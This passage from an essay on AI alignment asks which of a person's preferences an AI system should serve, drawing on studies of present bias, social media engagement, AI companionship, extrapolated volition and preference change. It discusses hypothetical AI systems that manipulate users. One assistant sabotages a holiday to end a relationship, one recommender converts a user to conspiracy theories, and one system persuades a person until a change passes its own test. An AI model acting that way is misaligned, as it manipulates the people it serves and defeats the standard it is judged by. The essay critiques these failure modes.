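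The case for following a person's earlier plan over her later choice thus seems strongest when she has learned nothing new in between and has shown that she wants to be held to her plans. In the example, Ben's figures are the same at both times, so he has learned nothing new, but we don't know whether he has shown that he wants this.

### What three procedures make of Ben

The long-run view evaluates every change with β = 1. It always gives an answer, which is its main attraction for a developer.

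A more cautious procedure treats a person's selves at different times as separate parties to the Pareto test. A change then makes Ben better off only if it benefits some of his selves and harms none. His self who plans in advance objects to X, and his self on the day objects to Y. A later self loses 5 units because of X, after its benefit has passed. If that self counts only what is still to come, he will object to any change that brings a pleasure now and a loss later, however large the pleasure and small the loss, which would rule out even a wonderful holiday that left a modest bill.

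The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that avoids this problem by relying only on choices. One option is better for a person than another only if she never picks the second when both are available. If she picks one in some settings and the other in others, the rule doesn't rank them. Ben accepts X on the day but refuses it in advance, so the rule doesn't rank accepting X against refusing it, and the same is true of Y. Ben's later preferences don't count, because by then he has nothing left to choose.

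Two further changes bring out the differences.

| Change for Ben | His choice on the day | Long-run view | Separate selves | Bernheim and Rangel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: +3 now, −5 later | Accepts (+0.5) | Worse off (−2) | Selves disagree | No verdict |
| Y: −2 now, +3 later | Refuses (−0.5) | Better off (+1) | Selves disagree | No verdict |
| +3 now, −2 later | Accepts (+2) | Better off (+1) | Selves disagree | Better off |
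| −2 now, +5 later | Accepts (+0.5) | Better off (+3) | Better off | Better off |

The stronger the bias, the more cases Bernheim and Rangel's rule cannot rank. Suppose a change makes Ben worse off by 2 now and brings a benefit later. He will accept it in advance if the benefit is above 2, but on the day he will accept it only if the benefit is above 2/β. With β at 0.5, the rule leaves the change unranked for benefits between 2 and 4. With β at 0.9, the range is only from 2 to about 2.2. If a person's choices also depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question, these can add more reversals, and there may be few pairs of options on which she never changes her mind.

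Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding, which would rule out Ana's acceptance of X. Present bias is harder to handle, because Ben understands his options both times. If the system set aside his choices on the day, the rule would give the same result as the long-run view, but if it set aside his choices in advance, he would get what he asks for on the day. The result would therefore depend entirely on which choices the system set aside.

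A Pareto rule also has to specify what the system may do when people's preferences don't settle whether a change leaves them worse off. If the system may act unless somebody is demonstrably worse off, Ben can't block X. If it must show that nobody is worse off, Ben blocks both changes and never gets Y, even though he would sign up for it a week ahead. The second rule is safer for a powerful system to follow, but it favours the status quo whether or not that is good for Ben.

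Sometimes the system can redesign the change instead. Suppose it can deliver 1.2 units of Y's later benefit immediately, as an interest-free loan would. Y then costs Ben 0.8 now and brings him 1.8 later. He values this at −0.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 = +0.1 on the day and at 0.5 × (−0.8 + 1.8) = +0.5 in advance, and the later Ben gains 1.8. All his selves accept the redesigned Y, so it passes every procedure in the table.

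### What a platform learns from engagement

Companies that rank social media posts have faced the same problem for years, because they mostly infer what users want from their behaviour in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The paper's model assumes the platform only wants its users to be happy, so any failure comes from misreading their behaviour, not from greed.

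Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate, forward-looking self. After each item, the deliberate self remains interested with probability q. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, against W for whatever else she could be doing. Once it ends, she would like to leave, but after each item there is a probability p that her impulsive self carries her on to the next one. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items she consumes is

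T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected value of the visit to her deliberate self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term of each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she consumed because she couldn't stop. The platform can see T but not S. Taking v = 2 and W = 1 gives the following results.

| Content | q | p | Items consumed (T) | Value to the deliberate self (S) |
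|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The platform cannot distinguish the last two rows because she consumes ten items in both, but her deliberate self gains nothing in one case and 10 in the other. As p rises, her engagement would climb steadily and then fall to zero above 0.83, where she stops opening the app.

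Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. If content that hooks the impulsive self is also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the value to the deliberate self is highest when p is about 0.55. Engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.9, where that value is zero again.

Whether such a user has become worse off depends on the baseline. She opens the app only if she expects the visit to be worth it, so on average she is never worse off than she would be without the platform. But compared with last month's ranking, her welfare may have fallen from 5 to 1 while she consumes nearly twice as much. A Pareto test that measured her welfare by engagement would count that change as a gain.

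All this assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the ones that matter. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about this assumption and treat those preferences as the user's actual ones. Their model therefore shows what can go wrong if the assumption is right, but gives no independent reason to accept it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based algorithm gives users what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said for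 each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to a chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected tweets whose authors expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards a political out-group (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

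This is weaker evidence against engagement than critics of social media might hope. People spent more time with the algorithm and, on average, said they liked its selection a little more. Its selection clearly conflicted with their stated preferences only on politics. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they gave their answers while reading rather than while planning ahead.

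The researchers then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each person chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, so the simulation doesn't show what a platform could do with a larger pool. Still, it suggests that people keep some of their partisan taste when they stop to think, so a system that corrected only for impulse would not remove it.

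### How much use people would rather avoid

A more direct way to measure self-control is to let people restrict their own future choices. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not override the limit immediately, so they had to keep to what they had chosen in advance.

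Limits were optional, but 78% of participants with access to the feature set limits that restricted their use, and they kept using limits into the final weeks. The feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature, which is hard to explain unless they expected their later selves to act against their current wishes.

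For three weeks, a second treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day during that time, and in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Use is therefore partly a habit, which magnifies the effect of each lapse. Using a model that combines the two treatments, the economists estimate that participants would use the apps for 48 minutes (31%) less a day without self-control problems.

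They also found that the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. This gives some support to Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that when users open an app, they know roughly how long they will use it.

People differ widely from these averages. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. If an AI system imposed the average correction on everyone, it would make many people worse off by the standards of both their planners and their choosers, whereas an optional limit would leave those who don't want it no worse off.

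Yet the optional limit fails the separate-selves test, because someone who blocks Instagram after 30 minutes harms their later self, who wants to keep using it. The test therefore seems too strict, since it would prevent an AI system from providing a tool that people want because it stops them from using an app for longer than they had planned.

The results may not apply to current products. The experiment ran in 2020, before short videos had spread across most platforms, and its surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues think that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. They also warn against inferring that social media leaves users worse off overall. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion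 to over $300 billion.

### Users who would pay for a platform to vanish

Estimates of what users gain from a platform are usually based on the payment they would demand to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what payment they would demand to leave TikTok or Instagram, both in this situation and in others. The students knew their answers could determine real payments and deactivations.

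| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If others keep their accounts | +$55 | +$47 |
| If the researchers also offer to pay other participants to deactivate | +$39 | +$37 |
| Compared with all participants at the university deactivating | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit together. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to quit their platform. The averages imply that a student would be $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than if nobody on campus had it. She loses $24 from TikTok being on campus, even if she uses it, and would lose another $55 by quitting alone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, users still placed a positive value on having the apps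 compared with nobody having them.

A student with no present bias (β = 1) and perfect foresight could still fall into the trap, because once her friends are on TikTok, quitting alone would make her worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

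Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and they may dislike social media more than those who declined. The answers also depend on the question. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for users to leave the platform together for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it, so some of the 60% may just have wanted a break.

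The trap again makes what a Pareto rule permits depend on the baseline, and correcting any individual's choices does not change this. An AI system following the rule could not introduce TikTok to a campus without it, because its arrival leaves many users and non-users worse off. Where TikTok is already present, the system could not remove it either, because that would hurt many of the 40% of users who would not pay to have it removed.

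### When wanting outlasts liking

The beta-delta formula assumes that people want things for the benefit they bring, even if they overvalue getting that benefit now. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives, and the two can diverge. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this divergence in people who talked to an AI system every weekday.

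Researchers adjusted the internal activations of an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes a day over four weeks. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points, because participants had grown slightly tired of the warm versions and fonder of the cold ones. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later.

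Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased over the month. People who had used them also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health over the cold ones. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an estimated one more would show this pattern.

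Sadness at the end of a chat is an imperfect measure of wanting, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad to lose something that is good for them. The classification also put every participant into one of four groups according to whether liking and wanting were rising or falling, so small changes may have placed someone in the worrying group. And since participants were told when to chat, the study can't show that anyone used the chatbot more than they had planned.

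If the pattern is real, though, it is a problem for the long-run view. Ben's plans conflict with his choices in the moment, so the system can follow his plans instead. But the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to intend more AI companionship, so a system that set β at 1 and asked what they wanted for next year might well find that they wanted a companion, and provide one. To notice the problem, the system would have to compare what people seek with how their lives go, and it would then be estimating their good from something other than their preferences.

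A system also can't assume that people who feel bad about a habit want help to stop. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners described growing more involved because the companion was always available and demanded little effort. Many also felt ashamed, but they attributed this to the stigma of dating an AI. Their shame may reflect how they expect others to see them more than any conflict between planner and chooser.

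### Whether there is anyone to uncover

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this whole approach. Like Sugden in his argument about framing, they see no support in psychology for the idea that each person has an inner, consistent chooser whose wishes we could discover by removing the person's errors.

Ben illustrates the difficulty because he never makes a decision with β = 1. Each day, he gives that day double weight. Even the planner rejects X only because all its effects lie in the future, and he would be as short-sighted as ever if someone asked him about today's lunch. The long-run view belongs to a hypothetical Ben, constructed by applying the planner's attitude toward next week to every moment.

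A defender could reply that Ben sometimes does the constructing himself. If he sets a limit on his phone, or asks the system to hold him to his plan, he has decided which of his attitudes should win, so nobody has to uncover a hidden preference. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set such limits, which suggests that many people would do this if they had a convenient way. But this reply doesn't justify correcting people who never ask, and in their case Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden seem to have the better argument.

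In *The self-unalignment problem*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks an AI system can go badly wrong if it tries to avoid taking sides by serving all of a person's conflicting wishes at once. He pictures a person as a set of parts with different goals, together with a process that turns what the parts want into action. If the system followed whatever came out of that process, then when someone asked for help to be more productive, it might get her to care less about her friends and hobbies. Alternatively, it could learn what each part wants and make every change that is a Pareto improvement for the parts. Kulveit objects that the result can conflict with the person's own way of bringing her parts together.

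In his example, a woman asks an AI assistant to choose a holiday destination for her and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, a fear she could overcome by moving in with a friend. So it books a horrible destination to make the couple quarrel. The assistant may be right about what the different parts of her want, but she asked for a holiday, and how to settle her doubts about the relationship was up to her.

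Kulveit has a related worry about Critch's result, under which a system gives more priority to whoever predicts better. If a system applied this within one person, the parts with a poorer grasp of the world would lose influence. An anxious part that keeps predicting disasters would count for less each time it was wrong, even though what it was trying to protect might matter just as much.

The redesigned version of Y can harm Ben even though each of his selves accepts it. Suppose Ben has a rule against borrowing because he knows that without it he would take the lender's offer of 1 unit today for 1.5 tomorrow, day after day. The interest-free loan is good for the Ben of the day, the planner and the later Ben, so the system offers it and he accepts. But accepting breaks his rule, and if the rule is then harder to keep, he may also accept the lender's next offer. A system that considered only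 what each self gained from the loan would miss this risk. To find it, the system would have needed to ask Ben how he stops himself from borrowing before it offered him the loan.

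## How far to take reflection, and how to keep the AI from steering it

If an AI system asked Ben how he stops himself from borrowing, his answer would show which of his desires he wants to guide his actions. That is part of his reflective preference. But most people have never fully worked out such an answer, so the system would have to estimate what Ben would say if he thought about it properly. Whoever designs the procedure decides what counts as thinking properly.

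### The settings of a reflection

The designer has to decide which facts and arguments Ben would consider, in what order, for how long, and with whom. They must also decide how far Ben could change any desires he came to dislike. All these choices can affect what he ends up wanting, whereas correcting his factual beliefs depends only on the facts.

The order in which a person considers cases can change what he concludes. Suppose Ben is deciding whether he wants the system to hold him to his plans. He first adds up what a month of borrowing from the lender cost him, and concludes that his planning self should be in charge. When he later hears about an uncle who saved for a retirement he didn't live to enjoy, he puts it down to bad luck. If he had considered the same two cases in the opposite order, he might have decided to live for the present and seen the lender's interest as the price of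 doing so. Y is worth +1 to him if he sides with the planner and −0.5 if he sides with the Ben of the day, so the order can determine whether he vetoes it.

The most far-reaching setting for reflection lets people revise their own desires. A smoker who hates his craving would presumably remove it if he could. But an overworked employee might use the same power to remove her wish for free time, and a system that simulated this would classify longer hours as harmless to her.

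### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to choose these settings for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky (2004) defines it clause by clause in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | True beliefs, such as which of two boxes contains a diamond |
| "thought faster" | Time and ability to find better ideas and weigh more arguments |
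| "were more the people we wished we were" | The changes people would like to make in themselves |
| "had grown up farther together" | The influence people would have on one another |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A check that people want the desires in question to count |

No clause fixes the order in which people meet facts and arguments, but Yudkowsky suggests measuring how uncertain an extrapolation is. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. Ben's preference about Y has spread if the system can't tell which story he would hear first. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana if he didn't have one but would stop wanting it once he did. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance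 he would find the result incomprehensible.

The system then looks for wishes that cohere across people. Coherence increases when more people share a wish or hold it more strongly, and decreases when others oppose it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so the majority would not necessarily prevail. A single person's mild objection can block a Pareto improvement, but it would make almost no difference to humanity's coherent volition. To weigh strong wishes against weak ones, the system must also compare the strength of different people's preferences, which the Pareto test avoids.

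Yudkowsky wants the system to need more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

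Where extrapolated wishes disagree, the system should mostly not intervene. The later account on Arbital gives an example in which nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips, but people never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips but not intervene over the toppings. It can also help a person whose own wishes conflict. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions has no best topping, but the system could let her choose from all three at once, or just ensure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

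Arbital suggests that if almost nothing coheres, the developers have probably defined extrapolation badly. But it warns them against trying one definition after another until the results look right, because they would probably stop at the first version whose remaining flaws were hidden. Yudkowsky's original proposal includes a safeguard: if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

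The proposal's main attraction is that people who disagree about what an AI should do might still agree on this way of finding out. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but would both let an AI settle it by the rules of evidence. It admits that such agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer. This limits what the agreement can justify, since someone who accepted the procedure may still object strongly to its result. Arbital also considers the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, so it is better read as an ideal than as a design.

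### Different procedures, different selves

Even flawless extrapolation might not give a single answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. He finds the view attractive but argues that people can't always aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often in the here and now.

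His argument starts from a machine whose goal is written in one place in its code. We could give this machine more knowledge and intelligence and check that its goal stayed the same. In human beings, by contrast, desires, beliefs and habits are mixed together, and the idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a consistent set of values. On this view, the procedure determines what a person's values are, so we can't choose a procedure by checking that it preserves them. We also can't check its result against an independent truth about what is valuable, because the view denies that there is one. Yet some procedures are clearly wrong, such as changing a person's values with a blow to the head.

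This challenges Yudkowsky's treatment of the man about to drink bleach, which relied on dividing a model of the man into values and beliefs. The division is easy when the only question is what is in the glass, but much harder when someone is deciding whether to forgive his brother.

Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or errors in logic that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had shown him the truth. Whether his reflective preferences are selfish depends on whether his ideal reflection includes the novel. Carlsmith also pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of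 happy puppies, and has no obvious way to tell whether his successor has discovered something or gone mad.

Reflection can still be useful despite such cases. Almost any sensible procedure for it would probably find that people don't want to drink bleach. Reflection is less helpful when an AI system has to judge a change on which sensible procedures disagree, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

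One reply is to use only the conclusions that all reasonable procedures share. If four procedures give Y values of +1, +1, +0.5 and −0.5 for Ben, the system reports that his reflective preference is unsettled. This is honest and seems right for anything irreversible. But adding a procedure can only reduce the number of shared conclusions, so whoever decides which procedures are reasonable also decides how often the system may act.

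Another reply is to let the person choose the procedure, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating "as we wish". If he chooses now, he may choose badly, for example by deciding to reflect under the guidance of a charismatic fraud. If his reflective self is to choose instead, the system first needs a procedure for finding that self. Whichever procedure he chooses can also lead him to approve of it afterwards. An altruist who leaves out the novel will stay an altruist and be glad he left it out, but if he reads it and becomes an egoist, he will be glad he read it. Still, a person may be entitled to choose how he reflects even if he can't prove that his way is best. Carlsmith similarly says that people can choose how much authority to give to their hypothetical selves.

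The most cautious reply is to stop when the person would no longer endorse the next step. Yudkowsky proposed such a rule for human beings 17 years before Carlsmith's essay. Under his rule, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view decides the matter. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to superintelligent AI, which he thought needed different precautions. There is still a good case for including it in a Pareto rule, because it leaves people able to contradict what the system reports about them.

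The rule is complicated because the person who endorses the tenth step may differ from the one who endorsed the first. If each successive self needs to approve only the next change, a long series of small changes can lead almost anywhere. But requiring the original person to approve every step in advance limits reflection to what he can already appreciate. A slaveholder in 1800, for example, might have refused to continue past the first uncomfortable argument.

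### Wanting only what one can get

People's circumstances may have shaped their preferences long before any AI system asks about them. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen observed the same process in people who reconcile themselves to deprivation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience.

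Suppose a woman who grew up in a village where girls leave school at 11 says she doesn't want to go to college. She may know what a degree costs and where it leads, so the AI system has no false belief to correct. She may also say the same when asked a year in advance, so she has no present bias. If the system gave the money for her place to somebody else, she would lose nothing she wants, and the change would count as a Pareto improvement.

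We can ask the woman whether she accepts how she came to have her preference. This is more modest than asking what she would want if she had grown up with better options. A woman who had grown up that way would have had a different life, and we would again have to decide which possible self has authority. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. For example, a pianist who injures his hand and trains himself to love teaching may fully endorse the change.

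Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and it would be insulting for an AI system to discount this on the theory that they have lowered their expectations, since they know what their lives are like and the system's designers may not. When a system suspects adaptation, that seems a reason to make a real offer and ask again. For the woman in the village, that might mean paying her fees, arranging a visit to the college and giving her time to think. If she still declines, the system should accept her answer.

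Adaptation is more troubling when the system, or the company that runs it, can profit from causing it. For example, a bank could make it very hard to reach a human adviser, wait five years until its customers have stopped wanting one, and then abolish the service. Judged by the customers' preferences at that time, abolishing it would leave nobody worse off.

### Passing the test by changing the people

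The same move would work with Y. After the corrections to Ana and Ben, only Carl still objects, because Y would bring him 2 but Dana 6. An AI system could leave Y as it is and spend a few months persuading Carl to care less about Dana's gains. Once he loses less than a third of a unit for each unit Dana gains, Y makes him better off. If he stops caring altogether, Y is worth +2 to him.

Carl might be happier for it, and he might have reached the same attitude by himself. But the same method could also change a good attitude. A sufficiently persuasive system could make people content with almost anything, and the result would pass a Pareto test based on their new preferences. The test is circular because the system has helped to create the standard it is judged by.

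*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In the extended model, actions can also change the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the value of an action depends on which θ's reward function is used to evaluate it.

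In their main example, an AI system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to normal. Normal Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both, Bob starts out normal, and the system plans for three days.

| Preferences used to judge | Conspiracies every day | No conspiracies |
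|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's final preferences | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |
| Bob's current preferences each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |

A system that follows Bob's current preferences accepts one bad day in return for the good days that follow. Over n days, it gets −100 + 100 × (n − 1), which is positive when n is above 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this standard, because they maximise clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that planned only one day ahead would leave the normal Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the planning horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

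Final preferences are no safer, as another of their examples shows. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes Alice's worries instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

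Following initial preferences would protect both Alice and the normal Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will go on showing him conspiracies and keep him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

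We can't decide which Bob to believe from the numbers alone. Suppose the system offers him violin lessons instead. He hates the first one, loves the rest, and loses interest whenever they stop. The table would be the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can change our judgement without changing the mathematics. The two cases differ in how the preference changed, and a test based only on the preferences before and after leaves this out.

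The researchers compare eight standards and find that all of them either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious standards is in effect a Pareto test within a single person. It allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Doing nothing therefore always passes, as Kanwal and Tran point out. The test rules out conspiracies, but it also rules out violin lessons, because the initial Bob objects to both.

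### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI system can't avoid influencing preferences, so developers should regulate how it influences them. People's preferences change anyway as they age, take on new roles and act on earlier choices, and even asking someone what she wants can affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | Would converting Bob be allowed? |
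|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values | Perhaps, if his new views fit together |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end of the period | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy | No, if the limit is tight |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind preferences do not grow | No, if the theories are false |
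| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it keeps her options open | Doubtful |

Reflective endorsement is the natural constraint for a reflective standard, but here it protects Bob least, because it relies on his final preferences. The limit on influence gives more protection. If Carl's half unit can change by at most 0.1, the system can lower it only to 0.4. Y is then still worth 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4 to him, so he keeps his veto. But the same limit would also stop a good argument from changing his mind completely.

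The limit also depends on the baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, as many adaptive preferences do. Another weakness of their formula is that it compares average expected preferences. Suppose a system is equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right. Her expected position stays in the centre, so the formula could register no influence.

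Their proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and it leaves others to set the limits and choose the methods of measurement. In Carl's case, a simpler safeguard would be to ask him, before any persuasion begins, whether he wants help minding less about Dana. If he says yes, both the earlier and the later Carl can endorse the change. If he says no, the system shouldn't count his later contentment in favour of Y.

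### Asking real people what is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who wrote *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to elicit considered values without simulating anyone's reflection. They recruited 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January.

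A GPT-4 chatbot then asked participants what an AI should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked what the slogan was meant to protect, or what the person had paid attention to when making similar choices. It summarised the person's answers on a "values card" that they could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

In the next stage, participants read three stories that GPT-4 had written about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. Whenever a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people think it wiser than other high-scoring values.

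Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well. When shown their own value alongside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

These figures are impressive for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction with a process that typically took 15 minutes. The study did not test whether participants still held the same values a month later. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write a story for each direction of change between two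 values and seeing how often a majority approves of both. When that happened, the approval would be evidence of GPT-4's storytelling rather than of a gain in wisdom.

The researchers also tested whether values collected for one request would apply to others. Participants chose cards written for their own request 38.2% of the time and those written for the other two 38.3% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards were too general to distinguish advice about an abortion from advice about homework.

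PageRank can also create the problem of small steps. If some participants think A wiser than B, and others think D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score, even if nobody has compared D with B. The researchers found some support for combining judgements in this way, but only over one intermediate step. The graph also ranks values for a group, so it can't show whether a particular change would leave Ana or Carl better off. To find out, a system would have to return to each person's own card and ask how it applies.

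All three researchers also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which extends the approach from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. Its central criticism is that a ranking of preferences does not record the reasons behind it. A woman who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. If her ranking changes, an AI system that has only the old and new rankings can't tell whether she has learned something or been manipulated.

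Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which record how values support, correct and balance one another. On one such account, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or reconciles two values that seemed to conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as ways of respecting the listener. Suppose Carl realises that he never minded Dana's wealth and had only felt left out. He can explain this change and check it against his own experience. He would have no such explanation if he had stopped objecting because the system wore him down.

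This seems a better way to tell Bob's violin lessons from his conspiracy theories than any comparison of totals. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical and report no new trial with participants. They also leave open how to tell whether an AI assistant is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating him. A persuasive system could change Carl's mind by flattery and then give him a respectable reason for the change. To check for this, an auditor could give the same reason to people in Carl's position who have never talked to the system. If the reason persuades hardly any of them, something else probably changed Carl's mind.

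## Deciding which preferences about other people count

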